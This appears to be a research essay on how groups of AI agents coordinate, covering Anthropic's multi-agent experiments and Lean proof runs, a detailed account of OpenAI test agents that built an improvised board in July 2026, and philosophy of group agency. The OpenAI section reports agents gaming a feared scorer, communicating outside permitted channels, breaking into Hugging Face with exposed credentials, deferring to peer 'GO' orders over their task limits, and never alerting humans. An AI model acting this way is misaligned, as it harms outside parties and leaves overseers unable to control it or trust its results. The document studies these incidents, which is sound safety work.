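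A shared forum can lead copies of the same model to behave differently, because it gives each a reason to do something the others are not doing. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and produced 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents that worked alone, with assigned places to search, found 21 flaws and produced 6.5 million tokens. The agents in the group also specialised in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them roles.

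The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the lone agents, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the core code, the only place the lone agents were allowed to search. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within the core code. The group's advantage may therefore have come mainly from its freedom to search anywhere, and a fairer comparison would give lone agents the same freedom. Still, the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, and the lone agents found nine that the group missed despite its much larger effort.

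When agents search separately, one agent's oversight doesn't damage another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, which required their pieces to fit together. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980, but few became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by staying in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on each other's code and still got most of their changes accepted.

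All the games were bad. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed one agent chief executive made little difference. A hierarchy evidently can't make up for agents' poor judgement of what makes a game enjoyable.

Groups also struggled to combine what their members knew. In another test, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were split among them. Across 400 trials per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in these groups could answer one another, unlike the scripted majorities in most conformity tests, and each held evidence that should have changed the others' minds.

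A group that listened to every lone voice could be misled by a liar. Anthropic tested this with an agent that relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. When that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still picked the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more trusting would worsen their results here, even though it would help in the first test. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off between resisting peers who are wrong and learning from peers who are right.

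### A proof with many authors

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

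The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform that solved the problem, adds that the agents had duplicated one another's work. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble in long projects, where the wording of statements drifts and repairing one part damages another far away. Its remedy is a single shared plan, which four kinds of agent build, check, prove and repair.

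The Fermat team's platform, Prove2Me, separates the work more strictly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that agents editing the same files interfere with one another, and that a change in one place can force the computer to recheck much of the rest. On the platform, each theorem is a separate item whose wording nobody can change once it is posted. If an agent can't prove theorem A directly but can show that A follows from B and C, it submits that argument, and B and C become new tasks. Once other agents have proved both, the platform marks A as proved.

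An agent can therefore prove B without knowing who posted it or how the proof of A works. The platform keeps all these links in a graph, and agents can look up which unproved statements are ready for work. An instance with a crowded context, or a new one with no context, can pick up where another stopped.

### How agents reviewed one another

Lean rejects an invalid proof however many agents support it, but it can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their sources. In the Fermat run, a badly worded intermediate statement could not make the final result false, because Lean checked the whole chain of reasoning up to a goal that a person had written. A false intermediate statement could still waste days of work, because it can't be proved.

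Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, a reviewer found that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and, in under three hours, proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false statement after giving only an argument for one case. Another reviewer calculated that case and found a counterexample. Both were Claude agents, but the difference in how they worked was enough to catch the error.

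The agents' notes also contain small cases of one agent giving way to another. One agent had misremembered a number that a colleague gave as 2. It wrote "let me just trust" the colleague, then worked the number out anyway and found that 2 was right. On the last evening, an agent objected to a statement that another had approved. The agent that had approved it rechecked its reasoning, found two mistakes and decided to post a correction. In both cases, the agent that gave way could check its reason for doing so. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they are not a fair sample of how often agents wrongly deferred to one another.

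The agents avoided conflict much as the Opus 4.8 agents did when building the game, by mostly staying out of one another's files. But separating the work also led to duplication. In the finished proof, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a Chinese project on part of the classification of finite simple groups. The project's system runs independent tasks side by side but lets agents change results that affect the whole project only one at a time. It also records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them, and passes doubtful cases to people. It worked 4.2 times as fast as a version that did everything in sequence.

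### A thousand agents, and a longer proof

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The table compares that run with the first one and with Axiom Math's project.

| | First Fermat run | Second Fermat run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
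| Human direction during the run | occasional priorities | none | staff directed the agents |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about a seventh as many | 43.1 million |

In the second Fermat run, one agent led and 999 helped. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the lead divided up the work and that agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Each agent had its own isolated computer, partly because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power. Each also had its own copy of the code and had to submit its proofs to a common version, where a grader checked them. A monitoring program screened every command before it ran. This setup left far less room for sabotage than the one in which three agents controlled the same machine.

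DAPLab concluded from the first run that an agent's working environment matters as much as the model. The second run shows that a specialised platform is not essential. It doesn't show how much the platform helped in the first run, because the second team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own projects and say that a proper test would keep the model fixed and change only the tools.

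The task probably mattered more than the hierarchy. Having a chief executive did little to help the agents building a game. But a proof divides into parts that a computer can mark right or wrong, so the lead agent didn't need good taste to know whether a helper had succeeded.

People played a much larger part in Axiom's project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, written by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), names 31 human contributors and includes the plan they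 gave the agents at the start. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

The work exposed many small errors in the published proof and 34 more serious problems. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where one published argument did not hold, and the finished proof takes a different route. Agents that deferred to the literature would have got stuck there, because the faulty step would not have passed Lean's checks. 虎嗅网 credits the repair partly to two specialists, Lyons and Solomon, so the repair is not evidence that the agents could have fixed the proof alone.

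## The message board built by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

Unlike Anthropic and Axiom Math, OpenAI wanted its agents to work separately when it launched tens of thousands of them on a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Each had its own task and was cut off from the rest, but about 1,200 of them found one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

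*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators reports having expected much less interaction among the agents, since reports that they were "leaving notes" had suggested only that they occasionally came across one another's files.

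### A shared problem and a shared mistake

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages, and it left a message there asking for ideas. It named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning that they had "found other agents".

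Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". Over the next few days, the agents on the board worked mostly on finding a way to fool this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for clues about how the scorer worked.

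The scorer the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had. Hundreds of agents agreed about the scorer, but nearly all were copies of one model relying on the same paper.

The agents did give up some other shared beliefs. When their computers began to reset without warning, one early theory was that the computers were running out of memory. Other agents then reported resets when plenty of memory was free, and the theory lost support. An agent could see a reset and keep working, but it could learn how OpenAI would score it only by submitting an answer, which ended its run.

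### Names and mailboxes

Agents chose their own names, usually after their tasks, and those with the same task sometimes added a letter to tell themselves apart. Wijk and colleagues traced messages back to the transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout. Agents also began their messages with "zz", which was useful to newcomers because it put their messages at the top of the list that everyone read. The founder may have got the idea from an existing entry called "zzhacked".

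Agents invented mailboxes at least twice. On the evening of 9 July, agent AIC71C set up a separate folder for messages addressed to it because the main list had become too long. It announced the folder and asked another agent to leave a result there, but nobody used it. About five hours later, 23619E had the same problem and the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first attempt. It noted that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. A few minutes later it tried to answer 23619B through a mailbox, found that 23619B didn't have one, and went back to the main list.

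About five hours later, 23619B left a message in 23619E's mailbox, and it later opened its own. The first clear case of copying came about three hours after that message, when another agent looked into a newly opened mailbox and decided to adopt the pattern. That agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

Allport's account of crowds fits the two inventions, since copies of one model met the same nuisance and thought of the same remedy. It fits the later spread less well, because the copying agent had seen an example and said it was following that example. AIC71C's mailbox was no worse an idea than 23619E's, but only 23619E's correspondent took up the offer. Small accidents like this can also decide which name wins in a naming game.

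### Holds, owners and vetoes

The agents developed rules for shared files and tools because one agent could easily wreck another's work there, whereas an agent that ignored the mailboxes harmed nobody. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and GO to tell them to proceed. A VETO was an objection that was supposed to stop a proposal. Only a file's "owner" could change it.

The ownership rule held in one case where it would have been easy to break. Agent B owned a file that a small team kept in a shared store. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy and tested it, but hesitated to put it back, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It then recalled that agent C had once waited for a time before making an emergency change, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, nobody vetoed the change, and D restored the file. When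 B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes itself.

D had a good practical reason to act at once, but it still looked for a way that the others would accept, and it found one in a precedent on the board. This suggests that the rule had become more than a habit each agent brought with it. The agents probably did bring the vocabulary, though, since words like "owner" and "hold" are common in software teams.

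The same procedure failed when an agent proposed a riskier plan, said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Agents see new messages only when they next read the board, so the others had practically no chance to object. None did, and the agent noted that there had been no veto and went ahead.

Some agents ignored holds. One agent found that someone had overwritten its files despite its HOLD, suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and decided to restore the files and post VETO. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint about an agent that was blocking a team's queue: "They ignored our pause requests." Other agents took holds seriously. When a leading agent in the attack asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step, another wrote that it needed to respect this and wait for a GO. In another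 case, an agent saw that many others were breaking a hold but decided to keep to it.

These rules were norms by the usual test, because agents objected when others broke them. They were fairly weak, since offenders in the published examples faced nothing worse than a complaint. They also protected only the agents. One agent found credentials for a cloud account whose owners had no say on the board. It reasoned that it was free to try the credentials because there was no hold on them and the board had not forbidden their use.

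### Signed messages

Anyone could post under any name. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered something. Soon afterwards, an agent called CDA23 announced that future GO messages would need a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Within two and a half hours, nineteen agents had published keys for checking their signatures, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages.

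A signature could show that a message came from the same agent as an earlier one, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. Not all the agents distinguished between the two. One considered whether to check a signature, ran the script it had received without checking, and reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation.

### How the attack drew in the board

On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read data on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the result, and a third posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

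Participation then climbed steeply. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, about 20% were taking part before the breakthrough and over 90% eventually did. The rise began around 06:00 UTC, and joining peaked between 08:00 and 09:00. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack around noon, and by 16:00 most messages on the board were about it.

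The figure describes agents that had spent hours among others who were openly cheating, and some of them took part only briefly. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never posted on the board. Le Bon would have called the agents' behavior contagion, but nobody measured how many would have attacked Hugging Face if they had discovered the same opening alone. Agents were already somewhat willing to do this sort of thing before the board existed. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that, during training in May, used somebody else's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file, apparently on its own initiative.

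The agents' stated reasons also suggest a calmer process than contagion. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour and tag every reason they found.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that all could use | 66 |
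| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Only a quarter cited an assignment and about a fifth mentioned helping others, so most agents apparently joined because they expected to learn something useful. This looks more like the informational influence described in the conformity experiments than the normative kind. However, much of their motivation came from the board, including the fear of a strict scorer and the hope that Hugging Face held clues about the scorer, so an agent could cite its own reason for a goal it got from others. The investigators also had no time to check the tags carefully.

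In some transcripts, the other agents' example influenced the decision to continue more directly. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that had stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had stopped wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. The GO message contained no new argument about whether the action was allowed, and the agent that posted it had no authority over the test.

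### Recruiters and sacrificed runs

Some agents had far more influence than others. PHASEONE[big] was the most prominent for much of the week. It arrived about ten hours after the first message with a large computing budget, decided to delegate, and sent out hundreds of assignments. (OpenAI asked the investigators to remove part of the agent's name, and they replaced that part with "[big]".)

The board was less centralised than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it describes a "sprawling hierarchy" with PHASEONE[big] as the new boss. While PHASEONE[big] was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work that could be traced back to it. Other coordinators became more important during the attack.

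Several projects needed experiments that could ruin the run of whichever agent tried them. PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent to find agents with little budget left and talk them into volunteering. One volunteer received a GO on the condition that it accept "permadeath", a video game term for dying without a second life. It agreed, believing that it was poisoned and could not pass anyway.

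KAM1196A took more persuading. It had promised to run an experiment, writing "We should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result would save hundreds, ending with "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the remaining budget, but that it should go ahead for "continuity and fairness". It decided to keep its promise, but the investigators are not certain that it ran the experiment.

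An agent called EARLY[big] also gave in, despite having a very large budget left. It worried that stopping early would lose it its own chance, then decided that chance was probably already close to zero.

The appeals to a promise and to fairness look like normative influence, since they are hard to explain as mere deference to other agents' knowledge. Participants in laboratory tests of conformity also rarely have to give up as much as these agents did. The agents gave up their chance of passing and the rest of a run that would have ended within days anyway. They didn't know how much they were giving up, because the recruiters' best argument was that a poisoned agent had already lost, when it actually had the one thing it needed to pass.

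Agents did not always accept such arguments. Agent 49903 had proposed a risky experiment on the scorer, and several others then tried it. Near the end of its own run, 49903 judged that the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit to the board, and it removed its version of the experiment minutes before submitting.

The agents on the board sometimes also tried to protect one another. An agent called 53927 volunteered, at another agent's urging, for a test that might permanently end its run. It never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents grew worried and then told everyone not to repeat the test.

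### Refusals, and why nobody raised the alarm

A few agents stayed out of the attack. One recognised malicious activity on the board and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes another that saw what its peers were doing and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. More often, agents with scruples refused some actions but still took part. For example, one kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

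The best-documented objection was to a plan to email the owner of a restricted dataset. The agent that had found a way to do this wanted to ask politely for access, but worried that the request might be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one dropped it. The objector's name differs only by a capital letter from that of 38148c, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

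The crowd in St Pauls also set limits, based on whom its members thought they were acting for. The agents' limit is stranger, since they were willing to break into a company's servers but not to send one of its users a misleading email. The objection to the email probably came from the model's training, because the agent gave ordinary ethical reasons and did not appeal to any values specific to the board. The board supplied the veto rule, which let one agent stop another by objecting.

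No agent tried to tell a human what was going on. Wijk and colleagues had a model search all the transcripts for agents that considered doing so, and found between three and six. One had noticed exposed credentials and decided reporting them was not its task. Others said they had no way to report anything, but did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, treating it as the proper authority. One agent that saw a private key in some logs called on the board for urgent containment, though another agent had presumably put the key there.

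This silence may not be a group effect. OpenAI had given these agents a task with no user to talk to, so an agent that had never seen the board might also have stayed silent.

### What lasted when agents stopped

Agents had been leaving notes for one another on an earlier board in OpenAI's systems since May, during training. In early July their heavy use of the package store caused an outage, and OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the store on 6 July. Two days later, new agents started another board, which attracted few users. About five hours after that, PHASEONE10841, unaware of that board, started the main one.

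The old messages were gone, so the new agents could not read their predecessors' plans or rules. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained their model while the earlier board existed, and in rare cases that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The habit could therefore have remained in the model's weights after the messages were lost. That explains why a board reappeared without assuming that the new agents were the same group as the old ones.

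Within the new board, agents passed on what they had learned more directly. PHASEONE[big] had the same task as the founder and asked for its notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file of its findings. PHASEONE[big] thanked it, referred to it as its predecessor, and skipped a check that the notes listed as done. The founder kept working alongside PHASEONE[big] for a while and later tested other agents' discoveries. It had also passed on the board's central mistake by telling PHASEONE[big] that the scorer was strict.

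The board also gave individual agents some continuity. When an agent's computer reset, its memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Agents began backing up their notes there. One agent found messages it had no memory of writing.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. Activity on the board fell, then fell again on 13 July after Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

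The group did not necessarily depend on its leaders. Many ordinary members stopped at the same time as the leaders, and by then the attack had failed to produce the clues the agents wanted. The remaining agents kept organising themselves, unlike Freud's panicking army. CDA23 became an important coordinator, and the rule about signatures dates from 13 July, more than a day after the others had gone.

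That rule is also the best evidence of a norm outlasting the agents that made it. Some time after 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board, adopted the practice of signing, and sent many more signed messages than the first set had. The investigation did not cover this period, so it is unclear whether the later agents refused unsigned orders or only copied the format.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. Using inherited tools doesn't require any sense of belonging to the group that made them. The next day, OpenAI disabled the places where agents had been posting.

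### Why these agents behaved as they did

About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Shared weights may explain why agents often understood messages that look too terse to make sense on their own. They also help explain why so many agents accepted the same error about the scorer. Shared weights alone don't explain how the copies came to do different jobs. That depended on their budgets, their tasks and what others asked of them.

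Impossible tasks played a large part in bringing the agents together. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to take part. The board was therefore a poor sample of the model's normal behavior, because the agents on it had the strongest reasons to cheat and the most time to do it.

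OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes the improvised channels grew out of this training. In one of the model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A model that has learned to treat messages from other agents as useful requests might accept an assignment from an unfamiliar agent even without any loyalty. The agents' frequent talk of "peers" and the "collective" may also come from this training.

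These explanations are compatible. Agents looked for help because their tasks were impossible, and the training made other agents likely to give it. Nobody has measured how much the messages contributed to the attacks on outside systems. Researchers could give the same model the same impossible tasks with an empty board, then with the real messages, and compare how often it attacks outside systems.

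A later OpenAI test shows that an agent's set-up matters a great deal. When the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, its tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. It would be useful to know whether this improvement holds when the model reads a board full of peers posting GO.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation concludes from this case and two others that a group of individually safe agents is often unsafe. That may well be true, but this case is a doubtful example because many of the agents were trying to cheat before they met. A better example would be a model that behaves well when working alone on an impossible task but badly after reading the board.

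### Two accounts of the same week

OpenAI's account agrees with the outside investigation on most of the facts. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It gives more space to agents that refused or argued, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did. The two accounts are compatible, since a few refusals among 1,200 agents can make little difference to the outcome.

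The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the group succeeded. OpenAI's technical report says that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". That fairly describes the break-in, but the agents had attacked Hugging Face to beat the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never discovered a general way to beat it, and OpenAI's own blog post says that the effort did not improve their scores.

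Both accounts include only what OpenAI allowed to be published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. The blog post does quote some. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts, so they paraphrased the rest, and the company could remove anything that was not already public. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

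OpenAI also chose the dates, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts come from 7 July or later, so there is little independent evidence about the earlier boards.

Within those dates the coverage is good. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and could link 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they had. The greater weakness is that people read only a small part of the material. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages, and Wijk and colleagues could only spot-check them. These analyses contained errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they covered. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious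 and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models on the board. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The mailboxes, the published keys and the times agents joined are easier to check against the messages, so they deserve more trust than the summaries of the agents' reasons.

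## When a group of agents counts as an actor

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents on the July 2026 board as a collective that had objectives and completed them. People talk about companies and governments in the same way, often meaning only that the managers or ministers want something. Philosophers disagree about when a group has aims of its own. The best-known accounts come from Margaret Gilbert, Michael Bratman, Peter French, and Christian List and Philip Pettit.

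### Acting together

Gilbert's standard example is two people out for a walk. If they are walking together and one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain, but if they just happen to be side by side on the same road, either can turn off without a word. Gilbert, who developed this account from *On Social Facts* (1989) onwards, explains the difference by saying that people who walk together have a joint commitment. Each has openly shown readiness to be committed with the other to walking as a body, and once both have done this, neither can cancel the commitment alone.

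In *Shared Agency* (2014), Bratman builds joint action out of individual intentions that interlock. Suppose two people are painting a house together. Each intends that they paint it, partly through the other's intention to do so, and each adjusts to what the other does. Their plans must also fit together. If one insists on red all over and the other on blue, they don't share an intention. Both must know all this about each other, but on Bratman's view they can share an intention without owing each other anything.

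People can act together without creating a new actor. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that when workers strike or villagers cooperate on a public good, the individuals are still the only agents, even if they share intentions.

### Organised bodies

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), French argued that a company is more than the people in it because it has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. When the directors vote in the prescribed way, the company has decided, whatever each of them privately wanted. French also distinguished aggregates from organised bodies, a distinction he developed in a 1984 book. The passengers on a bus are an aggregate, which becomes a different collection of people when one gets off, whereas a company remains the same company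 when an employee leaves.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit treat a group as an agent if it has views about how things are, aims for how they should be, and the ability to act on its views in pursuit of its aims. Any agent must meet the same conditions. Their simplest example is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. Pettit explains that it has to register each bottle's size, shape and position and adjust its movements to suit. A group's members may disagree bitterly, and List and Pettit allow that a group agent could arise without any joint intention.

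### The discursive dilemma

Polling a group's members may not reveal the group's view. Suppose a village committee of three must close a bridge if both its bolts are corroded and heavy lorries use it, and otherwise keep it open.

| Member | Are the bolts corroded? | Do heavy lorries use it? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
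| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for closing the bridge, and a majority also rejects closing it. If the committee votes only on whether to close the bridge, it keeps the bridge open, which contradicts the majority views on the bolts and the lorries. If it votes on the two conditions and follows the result, it closes the bridge against the wishes of two of its three members.

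A committee can even make a decision that every member opposes. If there is a third condition, that drivers have a safe detour, and each member rejects a different one of the three, then each condition still passes by two votes to one. The committee therefore closes the bridge, although all three members would keep it open.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of views if it treats all members alike and settles every question separately by the same rule. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its majority. This is List and Pettit's main reason for treating some groups as agents in their own right.

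Critics reply that members can manipulate such procedures. Ben could keep the bridge open by voting that the bolts are sound, even though he believes they are corroded. Cleo honestly votes the same way, so the committee finds the bolts sound although two of its members think they are corroded. Only Ben's private aim explains that finding, which is a good reason to examine the members as well as the group. But the finding still has effects of its own, since the repair crew will now leave the bolts alone.

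The dilemma arises only when members disagree about the conditions. Instances of one model with the same context will usually give the same answers, so their group view adds nothing to what any one of them would say. Instances that have seen different evidence can disagree, and then the group's view can depend on the procedure for combining their answers.

### Testing for a collective agent

List suggests that group agents, such as companies, are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures as the hardware instead of electronics. Like AI systems, companies combine information from several sources and need to keep their views consistent. He compares human organisations with single AI systems, but a group of AI agents could be both a group agent and an AI system. List noted that computer scientists had studied how agents in groups of AI agents interact more than whether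 the whole group becomes an agent.

Christian List argues that we should take group agents seriously because some explanations need them. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, whereas ascribing aims to the pedestrians on a street as a group explains nothing. List takes the success of such explanations as evidence that a group has views and aims. Followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett hold that being an agent just means being predictable when treated as a rational agent.

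Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the predictive approach into mathematics. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They then asked whether each country behaves as if it were maximising

$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the world total. $A_c$ measures what the country gains by polluting, $B_c$ how quickly that gain diminishes, and $D_c$ how much the world total harms the country. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and used the formula to predict the new pollution levels.

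The results depended on the voting rule. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, the formula cut the prediction error by 89% when each country adopted its median vote, and by 95% under a rule that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the formula did 9% worse than assuming no change. So how far a country acts like one agent depends on how it combines its citizens' wishes, as well as on what those wishes are.

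Any behaviour is consistent with some goal, because an agent that is indifferent to every outcome might do anything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if its policy changes with its circumstances. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a group cannot be such an agent if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system. Their simulation contained no language models, but researchers could apply the same idea to groups of them by changing what some members know or want and testing whether a single set of aims predicts how the whole group responds.

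*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, synergy, which is information found in a combination but not in its parts. Suppose a lamp is lit only when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing one switch's position doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty. The paper uses synergy to examine whether groups of language models are integrated, and concludes that the agents' capacity to reason about one another's thinking appears crucial to this integration. It also warns that synergy occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. Synergy is therefore evidence that a group is more than a collection of separate agents, but it doesn't show that the group has aims.

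### One agent in many places

On another view, a thousand instances of one model are a single agent acting in a thousand places, so there is no group. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews candidates for what the individual is, drawing on a list by the philosopher David Chalmers. The hardware is a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through many machines and one chip may handle many conversations. The model as it runs on one conversation is a better candidate, but some systems switch models partway through, so a single conversation would then involve several minds.

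*AI Identity* (2026), which deals with practical record-keeping, defines identity at more than one level. Two deployments of the same weights share one identity as a model, even if they behave differently. Each running copy also has its own identity, for anyone who needs to know which copy did something.

The single-agent view has some support, because copies often make the same choice without consulting each other, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents picked the same name for their working copy. But three copies of one model spent hours locking each other out of a shared computer because their users wanted the program in different languages. Their aims conflicted even though each could be described as trying to do what "my user" asked, since those words referred to a different user for each copy. Shared weights give instances a common character, but much of what they are trying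 to achieve comes from their contexts.

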